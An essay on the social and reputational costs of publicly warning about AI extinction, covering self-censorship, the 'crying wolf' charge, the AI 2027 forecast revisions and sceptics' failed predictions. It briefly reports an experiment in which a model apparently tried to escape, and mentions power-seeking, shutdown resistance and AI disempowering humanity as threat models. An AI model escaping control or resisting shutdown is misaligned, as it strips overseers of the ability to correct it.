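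Most of the evidence about the consequences of speaking or staying silent is testimony, which is biased in several ways. A researcher whose paper on extinction is rejected may blame the subject when the reviewers simply disliked the paper. People who spoke up and suffered no harm rarely write about it, and people who decided to keep quiet rarely explain why in public. Speakers also have a motive to exaggerate the harm, because a warning is more convincing when it hurts the person giving it. Advocates of plain speaking are tempted to understate the harm by remembering the conversations that went well.

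A better test would be to send the same letter to hiring committees or legislators' offices, with and without a sentence about extinction, and compare the replies. Nobody seems to have tried this.

### A subject researchers avoided

In spring 2023 a reporter at the White House asked whether it was "crazy" to worry that AI would kill literally everyone on Earth, and the press secretary couldn't suppress a laugh. David Krueger wrote *Facing AI extinction* for *New Scientist* that April to explain why so many of his fellow AI researchers also dismissed the worry.

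Before the deep-learning breakthroughs of 2012, Krueger already knew the argument that an AI might seek power and resist shutdown, but he assumed researchers had good reasons not to be concerned. After ten years in the field, he concluded that the main reasons were cultural and historical. Several rounds of hype had ended in disappointment, so by 2012 most researchers worked on narrower problems such as self-driving cars and had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence. When outsiders raised the question again, researchers were quick to dismiss them as ignorant and their worries as science fiction.

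This is one man's account of a whole profession, and he has taken a side, but it fits the history. After funding for AI collapsed in the 1970s and again around 1990, some researchers avoided even the term "artificial intelligence" for fear of looking like dreamers. The taboo covered promises as much as warnings, because someone who couldn't respectably say that human-level AI was coming could hardly say that it would be dangerous.

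Geoffrey Hinton had much less to fear from his colleagues. He had worked for Google since it bought his start-up in 2013, and the *New York Times* reported his departure on 1 May 2023. He denied on Twitter that he had left to criticise Google, which he thought had acted very responsibly. He wrote that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google.

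An employee may hold back even if he admires the company and nobody threatens him. We can learn little from Hinton's case about what would happen to a 28-year-old with a mortgage who spoke out. Hinton was 75 and told interviewers that he was getting too old for technical work. He gave up a job he might soon have left anyway, and got more attention than at any time in his career.

A June 2024 letter is better evidence about ordinary employees because it shows what they did. In it, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies to let staff raise safety concerns publicly without retaliation. All four of the current OpenAI employees withheld their names, while most of the former ones gave theirs. By September 2026, Evan Hubinger could publicly put the odds of extinction above 10% while leading a team at Anthropic. That suggests speaking openly had become less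 risky, though it is easier at a company whose own head warns of catastrophe.

### Weirdness points

Rationalists and effective altruists often think of reputation as a budget. In a 2014 LessWrong post, Peter Hurford told readers they had a limited number of "weirdness points" and should spend them wisely. He suggested that people who want a hearing for one strange cause avoid campaigning for several others at the same time, and that dressing smartly could help.

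The psychologist Edwin Hollander had described something similar in 1958 under the name "idiosyncrasy credits". In his account, members of a group earn credit by being competent and following the group's norms, and use it up by breaking those norms. A member with plenty of credit can behave oddly and still be influential, while a newcomer who does the same only annoys people. Hollander tested this in 1960 by planting a confederate in groups of students solving problems together. The confederate was usually right, but the students took his suggestions less readily if he broke the group's rules from the beginning than if he followed them at first and broke them later.

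Hollander's version is more useful because in it people can earn credit back. Someone should gain credit when their unpopular warning comes true and lose it when their predicted date passes without incident. Credit also depends on the group, so saying that AI may kill everyone uses it up in most Senate offices but earns it at a rationalist party.

Both versions seem to recommend softening a warning. An advocate with little credit could talk about AI-assisted bioweapons, which officials already worry about, and wait to raise superintelligence until they trust her. She could ask for safety reports before asking for a ban. Many people who work on AI policy have done roughly this.

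### Soares's case for courage

Soares (2025), in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, calls much of this cowardice. He wrote the post while promoting *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and later set out its main claims as a numbered list in the comments. Condensed and slightly rearranged, the list runs:

1. People who fear superintelligence often talk about something else because they expect it to go down better.
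2. It often doesn't. Listeners are more willing to discuss the real worry than speakers think.
3. People who raised the real worry and got nowhere often did so as if they were ashamed of it, which isn't a fair test.
4. Substitutes do damage even when they go down well. They take up time, confuse people who are trying to understand the problem, alienate possible allies and sound fishy.
5. Speakers mistake their own discomfort for evidence that the audience would react badly.

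By courage he means naming the problem plainly, which a person can do politely and while admitting that others disagree.

Soares supports the first two premises with an account of a dinner in late 2024. He had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds to an elected official, but the boldest thing anyone said was that future AIs might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that he had bigger worries, including that a superintelligence might wipe out humanity, and that this might start within three years.

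Soares's other main evidence is the praise for the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. They approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. People with a slight personal connection to either of them also responded well. But cold emails to celebrities such as Oprah Winfrey mostly went unanswered, and most people who work in AI declined to comment. The LessWrong moderator who chose the post for the site's front page found the argument only moderately convincing, because so much depended on how Soares had collected the endorsements.

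Several members of Congress praised the book in private, but none of them would endorse it in public at the time he wrote the post. This supports his claim that officials are more willing to hear about extinction than advocates assume. It also suggests that advocates have judged the political risk fairly well, since elected politicians were avoiding it too.

Soares and a friend also disagree about SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The friend helped draft it and thinks a slightly milder bill might have become law. Soares had wanted it to mention extinction explicitly. He argues that people who really expected everyone to die would hardly ask companies for annual safety reports, and that politicians such as Ted Cruz and JD Vance therefore saw such rules as ordinary interference in a growing industry. He admits that the veto fits both explanations equally well.

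Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI-safety group Redwood Research, asked who would have switched from opposing the bill to supporting it because it was stronger. It surely wouldn't have been the companies and investors who lobbied for the veto. Soares didn't name anyone. He recalled telling the drafters that an explicit bill would be less likely to pass but would do more good for the public conversation, and added that this could be hindsight. That trade-off is defensible, but it means that speaking plainly has a downside.

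Shlegeris also attributes most of the change in Washington to improvements in AI. Soares answers that congressional staff were already receptive in the summer of 2023. Outsiders can't check what was said in private meetings, and another commenter remembered that year differently. While working on a report written mostly in 2023, he met remarkable resistance to printing the word "extinction", or even "AGI". By 2025, he wrote, entire government offices took the subject seriously, and caution no longer helped. If he is right, Soares's advice was good in 2025 but might have been bad two years earlier. Soares's friend has the same reservation.

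The third premise has a practical difficulty. Soares had written that people should present their concerns as obvious and sensible. Shlegeris finds it really annoying when someone treats a contentious claim as obvious, because it makes the listener wonder whether the speaker thinks he's an idiot. He prefers to state his worries plainly and signal which of them will sound strange. For example, he thinks people accept "AI is a huge deal" more easily than "the AI might want to take our stuff". Soares agreed that speakers should consider what their audience believes, so their views on tone are fairly close.

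They are further apart on the last premise, because some people hedge for reasons other than fear. One commenter puts the risk nearer 25% than 90%, and can imagine many ways a campaign to stop AI would make things worse. He gives the example of the Iranian leftists who confidently said that the Shah's regime had to stop, and then got the Islamic Republic. Soares answers that someone can be torn between 25% and 90% and still be quite sure that the race to superintelligence is reckless. That is true, but it doesn't address the commenter's doubts about what would replace the race.

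A PauseAI campaigner who had changed his mind supported Soares on the drawbacks of substitutes. He used to think that people who joined for any reason would later come to care about extinction risk, as people who go vegan for the environment often start to care about animals. The organisers of "Artists Against Generative AI", a Facebook group of about 80,000 people, agreed to share PauseAI's material, but nobody acted on it. Campaigns about copyright also got little attention. One failed recruitment drive is weak evidence, but it is a useful check on surveys like that of Trippenbach and colleagues, in which messages about jobs easily beat messages about extinction, because people can find a message compelling and still not join anything.

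The case for courage is most persuasive as advice to someone who has already decided to raise the subject, because an official who hears only about bioweapons this year may feel misled when the same advocate returns next year to say that everyone is going to die. The case is less persuasive as advice about how to pass a law, since a supporter who agrees with only half of the argument can still vote for it.

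### The accusation of helping China

People laughed at Krueger's subject in 2023. Three years later, he was defending it in the Capitol, and the critics were raising questions about loyalty instead.

On 29 April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders hosted a discussion there about the existential threat of AI. Krueger and the physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, took part along with two Chinese academics, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi, who heads an AI-safety institute in Beijing. In March Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had unveiled a bill to halt data-centre construction until Congress passed broader rules for AI.

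Some of the accusations that followed went further than others. Michael Sobolik, a China specialist at the Hudson Institute, said he respected Sanders's concerns but Americans shouldn't discuss them in partnership with the Chinese Communist Party (Fox News' *Bernie Sanders' plans to schmooze with top Beijing AI experts ignites backlash*). The Dossier's *Bernie's Beijing Panel and the Horseshoe AI Doomers* argued that only China would benefit from an American slowdown, and described its advocates' worldview as one of "unilateral disarmament". Daniel Greenfield, in *China is Infiltrating the Anti-AI Movement*, took the panel as proof that Sanders's hostility to AI had never been organic.

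Sobolik's objection has a factual basis. Xue chairs an expert committee on AI under China's science ministry, so he was hardly speaking as an independent scholar. But anyone who wants an agreement with China eventually has to talk to someone from China, as American physicists did with their Soviet counterparts at the Pugwash conferences during the Cold War. According to the newsletter Pekingnology, the *Wall Street Journal* reported a week after the panel that the White House and the Chinese government were themselves considering AI as a topic for Donald Trump's summit with Xi Jinping.

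The Dossier's point about disarmament works better against Sanders's bill than against his panel. The bill would stop American construction without requiring anything of China, whereas the panel was about cooperation that would restrain both countries. China may not want that cooperation. It later rejected Dario Amodei's call to slow down, according to a headline Shapira collected for a podcast that autumn. This is a good reason to doubt that a treaty is close, but it doesn't mean that people who ask for one are serving Beijing.

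Amuse on X's *Beijing's Trojan Horse* (2026) makes a subtler accusation, that a network of American institutions has policies that reliably help China, whether or not the people inside know it. No particular activist needs to be taking Chinese money. An advocate can't defend herself by opening her accounts or explaining her motives, because the accusation doesn't depend on either. The standard is also too broad. Nvidia has lobbied for permission to sell more advanced chips to China, which helps China rather directly, but few would describe the company as part of a Communist influence operation.

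In *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash*, J.D. Capelouto (2026) reports that experts thought it far-fetched that China was meaningfully driving the opposition to data centres. Samm Sacks, who studies technology in both countries, told him Chinese state media tend to exploit arguments Americans are already having. Capelouto also mentions a *WIRED* report that a group backed by technology figures had paid influencers to make videos presenting China as a technological threat. In NonZero's *AI and the New McCarthyism*, the writer Robert Wright compares the treatment of Sanders's panel to McCarthyism and says investors and executives such as Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's Greg Brockman fund it. He adds that Sanders's talks with China bother these people less than his wish to regulate them. That may be so, but their motives don't make the accusation false, just as Amodei's motives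 don't make his warnings false.

Sanders also drew criticism from his own side, where AI-ethics critics objected to his taking extinction seriously at all. Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna devoted an episode of their podcast to the panel, and the episode description called it the latest stop on "Bernie's descent into doomerism" (Bender and Hanna (2026), in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*).

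None of this seems to have isolated him for long. *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September Sanders and Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, both called for stronger oversight of AI at an event called the Pro-Human Assembly. Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the next day. Around the same time, the other side was facing consequences too, and Brockman backed out of a second $25 million donation to a political fund that supports the AI industry. Wright joked to Shapira that the swarm of OpenAI agents deserved most of the credit for the change of mood.

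### Pressure from one's own side

A sceptic on the EA Forum has complained of strong social pressure on effective altruists to take AI doom seriously. He suspects that some who think it is nonsense say something diplomatic about uncertainty instead. Another participant who leans sceptical hadn't felt censored, but complained that people had mostly ignored his arguments. A third pointed out that sceptics may tone their views down among effective altruists while believers tone theirs down everywhere else, so each group feels it is the one holding back.

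This pressure can distort the numbers people give as well as keep people silent. On the same forum, one commenter attributed an estimate near 5% partly to deferring to more worried experts "at a discount", and noticed that this might reward exaggeration. If listeners knock two-thirds off whatever they hear, someone who wants them to believe 15% has to say 45%. Another commenter accepted that the incentive could exist but hadn't seen anyone act on it.

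People who are more pessimistic than the AI-safety community also feel unwelcome there. In *When the Alarm Bell Is Silenced*, the pseudonymous outsider funnyfranco (2025) argues that safety researchers are allowed to say that the problem is hard and time is short, but not that it is too late. He writes that anyone who says it is too late becomes "a defeatist, a crank, a demotivator". He thinks many researchers privately agree with him but keep quiet because nobody gets grants for admitting defeat.

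His essay scored −5 on the EA Forum, which he could take as confirmation, but readers may have disliked it for other reasons, including a long digression about winning an argument over free will at university. He offers no private messages or surveys to show what researchers secretly believe, and he admits that he has no job or funding in the field to lose. Strangers outside the community did, however, tell him to kill himself because of what he had written about AI.

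Campaigners also try to damage the reputations of people who join AI companies. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US calls the philosopher Joe Carlsmith a sellout for taking a job at Anthropic, and says nobody can be serious about safety and work there. Liron Shapira, a member of her organisation, interviewed her at length about such quarrels in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*. The quarrels also involve Yudkowsky, Zvi Mowshowitz and Shapira himself. Elmore thinks the difference between the two sides is large, though she accepts that some people would call this the narcissism of small differences. Her reasons are that she wants elected governments to decide whether anyone builds superintelligence, and believes many people with shares in these companies are hoping their own company wins.

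The psychologist Geoffrey Miller went further in the comments on Soares's post. He wanted people to denounce AI developers as "traitors to our species", ostracise them, and offer them redemption later if they became whistleblowers. He argued that campaigners against slavery and landmines succeeded by stigmatising both, and that people who won't condemn anyone don't sound as if they believe their own warnings.

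Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, replied that this would not make him want to talk to such people. By then the thread had turned to Adolf Eichmann, and Barak, who lost much of his extended family in the Holocaust, found the Nazi comparisons abhorrent. Another commenter wrote that he works on AI capabilities at Anthropic because he thinks it reduces the risk overall, and put the chance that this was a horrible mistake at around 25%. Outsiders learn from admissions like this, and they will hear fewer of them if people are publicly condemned for making them.

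A small movement also risks what little standing it has when it condemns people. One of Miller's critics suggested that calling meat-eaters evil may work where most people are already vegetarian, but backfires where hardly anyone is, because bystanders have to decide which side is being unreasonable. Miller answered that most people are already worried about AI but don't know they are the majority. If so, the movement's first task is to make them aware of it.

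### Ten people who might speak

The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" for misstating one's views in public because of social pressure. It makes public opinion hard to judge, because each person who keeps quiet makes speaking look riskier to the next. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed that the outcome in such a group can depend heavily on one person.

Suppose ten researchers all fear extinction from AI, and each will say so once enough others have. The first will speak even if nobody else has, the second once one other person has, the third once two have, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for nine. The first speaks, which is enough for the second, and the two of them are enough for the third, and so on until all ten have spoken.

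A second group is identical except that its second person is slightly more nervous and waits for two others to speak instead of one. After the first person speaks, the second and third are both still waiting to hear another, so they stay silent, and so does everyone after them. A journalist who visits the first group will report that the profession is alarmed, while in the second she will find one alarmed person and nine who seem untroubled, even though everyone in both groups believes the same thing.

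The silence also misleads people inside the group. Krueger assumed for years that his colleagues had good reasons not to worry, and some of them may have assumed the same about him.

A joint statement can restart the chain because it lets several people speak at once. In the nervous group, the second and third researchers only need to sign with the first, so each appears alongside two others. Three people speaking is enough for the fourth to join, and then the rest follow. To protect signers from appearing alone, an organiser can promise not to publish until a certain number have signed.

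The 2023 extinction statement worked partly in this way. Krueger suggested the single-sentence format to the Center for AI Safety. The centre wrote in its introduction that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that the statement was meant to create common knowledge of how many experts shared those concerns. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told the *New York Times* that many people had been expressing such concerns privately.

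An earlier survey supports him. In 2022, before the public warnings, 738 machine-learning researchers answered questions about the long-run effects of advanced AI, and 48% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10% or more. Only about one in six of the researchers contacted replied, and those who were worried may have been more likely to reply. Still, many researchers were evidently worried before it became easy to say so.

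The threshold model also gives a reason not to treat every signature as evidence of belief. The tenth researcher speaks only after everybody else has, and might sign without believing much of the statement because refusing would by then look odd. A long list of names shows that signing has become safe, but some signers may now be falsifying their preferences in the other direction.

Speaking as a group is safer, but it limits what a statement can say because even the most reluctant signatory has to accept the text. The 2023 statement is 22 words long and proposes no policy, so Sam Altman could sign it and continue building AI. A group also doesn't protect all its members equally. An employer can still punish a signatory who works for it, which may be why the OpenAI staff who spoke out in 2024 stayed anonymous even as part of a group.

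The members of Congress who praised Soares's book in private may have been waiting for one another to speak publicly, like the nervous researchers. Warren's support for a pause, a day after Sanders and Bannon appeared at the same event, would fit that explanation. A simpler explanation would also fit, which is that the attack on Hugging Face and the uproar over Jacob Coxon's resignation alarmed many politicians at once, and each would have spoken up regardless of the others.

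## Forecasts whose dates pass

When people publicly warn of extinction and the date in their forecast passes without disaster, critics can say they cried wolf. In December 2024 the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose said that AI-safety advocates already had this problem, because "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world".

In Aesop's fable, the shepherd boy who cries wolf is lying. People who accuse AI forecasters of crying wolf often mean only that a warning came to nothing, which can happen in three ways. The forecaster may have made a false prediction, as William Miller did about Christ's return. She may have warned of a real risk of something that then didn't happen. A surgeon who gives a patient a 10% chance of dying on the operating table hasn't made a mistake if the patient survives. Or people may have listened to the warning and prevented the harm.

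Successful prevention is hard to recognise afterwards. In the 1990s programmers warned that computers that stored years as two digits would mistake 2000 for 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, little went wrong when the date changed, and many people decided that the panic had been silly. The repairs fixed real faults, but Italy and South Korea had done much less and also had few problems, so some of the money was probably wasted.

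### What a quiet year should cost a forecaster

Suppose a listener can't choose between two forecasters. One puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by a certain date at 10%, her rival puts it at 0.1%, and the listener thinks each is equally likely to be right. The date passes without a catastrophe. The chance that the first forecaster was right should then be

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.999} \approx 47\%$$

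She has lost very little, because she had said herself that nothing would probably happen. If she had put the risk at 95%, the listener's trust should collapse:

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.05}{0.5 \times 0.05 + 0.5 \times 0.999} \approx 5\%$$

One failed warning at 95% would do as much damage as nearly thirty failed warnings at 10%.

A critic could fairly object that if a date passing without catastrophe hardly counts against the forecaster who gave a 10% chance, it hardly tests her either. The listener's confidence in her rival rises only from 50% to 53%. To find out which of them is better, the listener needs their forecasts of events that happen sooner and more often.

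If 2030 passes without catastrophe, audiences may well punish a forecaster who gave a 10% chance of AI killing everyone by then as harshly as one who gave 95%. Headlines tend to leave out the probability. "AI could kill everyone by 2030" fits both forecasts, and in 2030 people will remember the headline. Some people hear any stated chance as a prediction that the event will happen. Both forecasters are also called doomers, so one's failure counts against the other. If caution earns no credit, a forecaster who wants attention has little reason to say 10% instead of 95%.

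Careful wording can also make a warning easy to miss. In November 2026 Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research wrote that there was a "maybe 20%" chance of misaligned AI stopping people from going about life normally within a year, for example because they were dead or enslaved. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, complained that Shlegeris had hidden the threat behind dry qualifiers, while protesters with posters reading "AI WILL KILL US ALL" at least made their point clearly. If the year is uneventful, the same calculation would cut a listener's trust in Shlegeris from 50% to 44%, but the poster wouldn't be proved wrong because it gives no date.

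### The search for a failed prediction

In early 2025, an EA Forum writer who is worried about extinction looked for the failed predictions that the crying-wolf charge implies. The writer began with a venture capitalist's claim that people had once thought everything from trains to electricity would end the world. The writer found nobody who had expected either technology to end humanity, though Victorian doctors did speculate that the jolting of trains drove passengers mad. The Large Hadron Collider was a closer match, because in 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop it, fearing it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. But physicists overwhelmingly agreed that the collider was safe, and AI researchers have no such agreement about superintelligence.

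The writer then asked on Twitter for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had proved false, and judged that none of the replies qualified. The 2023 pause letter and the extinction statement give no dates for a catastrophe. OpenAI delayed releasing GPT-2 in 2019 because it feared misuse such as disinformation. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton expected smarter-than-human AI within 5 to 20 years, a forecast that can't be proved wrong before 2043.

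Two replies came closer. The Future Society, a policy non-profit, had proposed strict rules for models trained with as few as 10²³ computing operations, although companies had already released larger ones. Somebody else recalled Stop AI claiming that every model above that size risked extinction, but the writer couldn't check this. A proposal for regulation isn't a prediction, but if campaigners demand emergency measures against a model that turns out to do ordinary work such as writing emails, officials will find their next demand easier to ignore.

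The search was a weak test, as the writer admitted. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the tweet, and most of the writer's followers already agreed. It also looked only for predictions about AI. In 2022 the researcher Ben Garfinkel pointed out that Eliezer Yudkowsky, when he was about 20, had argued that transformative nanotechnology would probably arrive by 2010 and cause extinction by default. Yudkowsky now avoids giving dates for AI, but he did take $100 from the economist Bryan Caplan in 2017, and owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 2030. (He said he was partly hoping to exploit Caplan's record of winning bets.)

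Advocates can also exaggerate evidence without predicting anything, as readers of the EA Forum post pointed out. One researcher objected that a popular account, AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes, had made a laboratory experiment sound as if a model had tried to escape in the real world. Another reader checked and found that the account had quoted the researcher almost word for word. However, it had left out the important fact that the researchers had set up the situation.

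The EA Forum writer concluded that AI-safety advocates hadn't cried wolf so far, but that the charge would be fair if AI capable of disempowering humanity didn't appear within ten years. *Consider chilling out in 2028* (Valentine, 2025) proposed an earlier date, arguing that LessWrong's readers should stop and seriously reconsider their focus on doom if 2028 felt basically like mid-2025. Valentine suspected that they would instead say timelines were a little longer than they had thought but AGI was just around the corner. A friend had compared this to a Shepard tone, which seems to rise forever but repeats itself.

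Agreeing on such a test before anyone knows the result is a good idea, but "basically like" is hard to define, as Valentine acknowledged. AI could improve a great deal by 2028 without becoming any more likely to kill everyone, and each side would then claim to have passed.

### The year in the title

Yudkowsky has criticised the title of AI 2027 for the same reason that critics of doom like it, which is that it names a year that could discredit the forecast. In a LessWrong discussion he said its authors were "sacrificing credibility come 2027" for short-term gains at the expense of more cooperative people. He has long compared swapping timelines to swapping star signs. If 2027 ends quietly, critics will use the title against people who never named a year as well as against its authors.

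Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the team had interviewed Yudkowsky early in the project and would probably have changed the title if he had objected. Kokotajlo remembered arguing for "What Superintelligence Looks Like", but when he checked the team's survey, he found that it had been his third choice, behind "What 2027 Looks Like" and "Crunchtime 2027". Even the third choice came with the web address superintelligence2027.com. He now thinks that, of the three, only "What Superintelligence Looks Like" would have been better than the title the team used.

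Oliver Habryka defended naming the year. He thought that people who believe AI will arrive so soon should say so loudly, partly so that others can correct them when it doesn't. Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher, thought the forecast too aggressive but wouldn't worry about the title. He argued that if AI is obviously transforming the world by the end of 2027, nobody will mind the date, and if it still looks like a normal technology, calling the scenario "AI 2029" wouldn't have helped. His argument leaves out the case in which AI is alarmingly capable by then but humans are still plainly in charge, which would give critics an easy target even though much of the forecast had come true.

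The authors had tried to qualify the date from the start. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", but people rarely repeat subtitles. Eli Lifland, another author, says in AXRP's *50* (2026) that the name made readers focus on timelines more than the team had expected, and that some were annoyed to learn that 2027 wasn't the authors' median.

### A disappointing model and a sudden revision

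In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5. Sam Altman had said the model made him feel "useless relative to the AI", but users ran into bugs, and many thought it was worse than its predecessor for everyday work. David Sacks said "the Doomer narratives were wrong", and Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong".

Late that year, *MIT Technology Review* published a collection based on interviews with 20 people who study or advocate AI safety. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* reports that most now expected dangerous systems slightly later than they had a year before. "Thank God we have more time," said the researcher Jeffrey Ladish. The interviewees still believed in the danger. Stuart Russell said the case for concern "isn't about imminence", and Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thought AGI would deserve far more attention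 even if it were 30 years away.

Russell is right that the core argument contains no date, but its urgency depends on one. Advocates who use a short timeline to get a meeting with an official can't expect the official to forget it later. Sacks made the opposite mistake by reading too much into one disappointing product. It was some evidence that progress was slower than people had feared, but very little evidence about what a superintelligence would do. Most of the hype had come from Altman, who was selling the model.

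AI 2027 makes more checkable predictions than most warnings do. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, was 74.5% in mid-2025, below the predicted 85%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The leading company was at most about two months ahead of its rivals, compared with the predicted three to nine.

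In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that speed, this would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, from late 2027 to mid-2029. The forecasters graded their own predictions, and one reader complained that a prediction about companies "frequently" updating their models was too vague to grade. But they published their failures along with their successes. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) put the pace as of October 2026 at 70–90% of the scenario's.

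*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) record that the forecasters moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved them sharply earlier. The table separates the milestones because forecasts of different milestones aren't comparable. An "automated coder" is an AI that a company would keep even if it had to lose all its human software engineers. A "superhuman AI researcher" would be worth more to the company than the best human researchers working without AI.

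| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | AGI | Kokotajlo's median is 2028 |
| Early 2026 | AGI | his median is 2030, with a 20% chance by the end of 2027 |
| Early 2026 | automated coder | his median is late 2029 |
| April 2026 | automated coder | his median is mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | superhuman AI researcher | he gives an even chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | superhuman AI researcher | all the authors think it likely in 2027 |
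| November 2026 | AI that can do all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028, depending on the author |

The November revision relies mainly on a report by METR. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of help from AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7, which puts this one measure five months ahead of their scenario. In the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been less than 4%. Kokotajlo wrote that he was "scared, sad, and angry".

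Revising a forecast both earlier and later is a good sign, since a prophet who misses his date only postpones it. But when something happens that a model gave such a low probability, either the evidence or the model is probably wrong. A search for the model's mistake reached no firm conclusion. One of the new estimates still uses the model but keeps only the simulated futures that match METR's figure, so it depends on the model's most extreme runs. Its median is February 2027. Simpler methods that extend recent trends mostly give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

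The evidence is also disputed. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important data as proprietary, and that OpenAI, using a similar measure, found its own progress had sped up only slightly. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* adds that, from June to October, the length of real work tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI grew much more slowly than AI 2027 projected.

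Zvi, who expects rapid progress, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. He also writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that "past predictive failures are not what is important", because what matters is what happens next. That makes sense for someone who can judge the new evidence directly, but a reader who can't see the redacted data has to rely partly on the forecasters, which makes their record important.

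Some of the new warnings have dates that will pass soon. Lifland fears that humanity might no longer control its future within 3 to 12 months. Paul Christiano, now on OpenAI's board, sees a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. AI 2027 assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. If companies slow down a little and no superhuman researcher appears in 2027, its authors can say that the warning worked while their critics say that it was false. The authors could avoid some of that argument by stating now how large a slowdown has to be to count, and whether Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model is large enough.

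Newspapers are already confusing the details. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) says the authors brought their timeline forward by five months, but they think AI's contribution to research is five months ahead of the story. Lifland's own median moved by about three years.

### The sceptics' record

Sceptics have made failed predictions too. In January 2022 Yann LeCun said on Lex Fridman's podcast that a model trained only on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table. Within about a year, OpenAI's chatbots were answering such questions correctly. In July 2025 Gary Marcus dismissed former Google head Eric Schmidt's forecast about AI's progress in mathematics as "pure fantasy". In September 2026 OpenAI claimed to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, the most famous open questions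 in mathematics. Mathematicians haven't yet validated the proof, but by October AI had produced results on hundreds of other open problems.

Benjamin Todd has compared forecasts from several kinds of forecasters with what happened. Some of the forecasts come from a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which he joined in August 2025.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
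| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems | Todd, more optimistic than most: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time | most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
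| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves a mathematics problem such as a Millennium problem | AI researchers' median: about 2054 | claimed in September 2026 |

Superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI progress more than the experts did. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. In a tournament it ran in 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal scores in July 2025.

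The calculation that lowers trust in people after failed warnings also applies here. If a listener had thought the superforecasters and somebody who said 20% equally likely to be right, trust in the superforecasters should have fallen from 50% to about 10% after the Olympiad. Few people seem to have judged them as harshly as they would judge a doomer who got a date wrong, perhaps because sceptics rarely put a year in the title of a forecast.

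Some forecasts were too high. Forecasters in one survey expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but the best model got 81%. A forecaster can also expect AI to do very well on tests and still think AGI is decades away, because he doubts that the tests measure much. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes this as a crucial difference between Lifland and the company Mechanize. High scores don't refute that kind of scepticism. Not all predictions of fast progress have come true either. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) finds three of Leopold Aschenbrenner's major predictions on track, four undecided, and one clearly wrong, his prediction that open-source models would fade.

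Sceptics have a better record on AI's effects. Richard Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, accepts that people who say "AI will never do X" keep losing, but asks where the growth and the job losses are. Todd also sees no large effect on GDP or employment so far, which is what he and most other forecasters had expected. An extinction warning is a claim about effects as well as capabilities, so a good record of forecasting AI's mathematics scores supports only the part about capabilities.

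### How much trust do false alarms destroy?

About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, so weather forecasters have worried for decades that people will stop heeding warnings. In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas that had recently had more false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12–29% more deaths. These areas may differ in other ways, but the result suggests that false alarms can lead to deaths by reducing trust in warnings.

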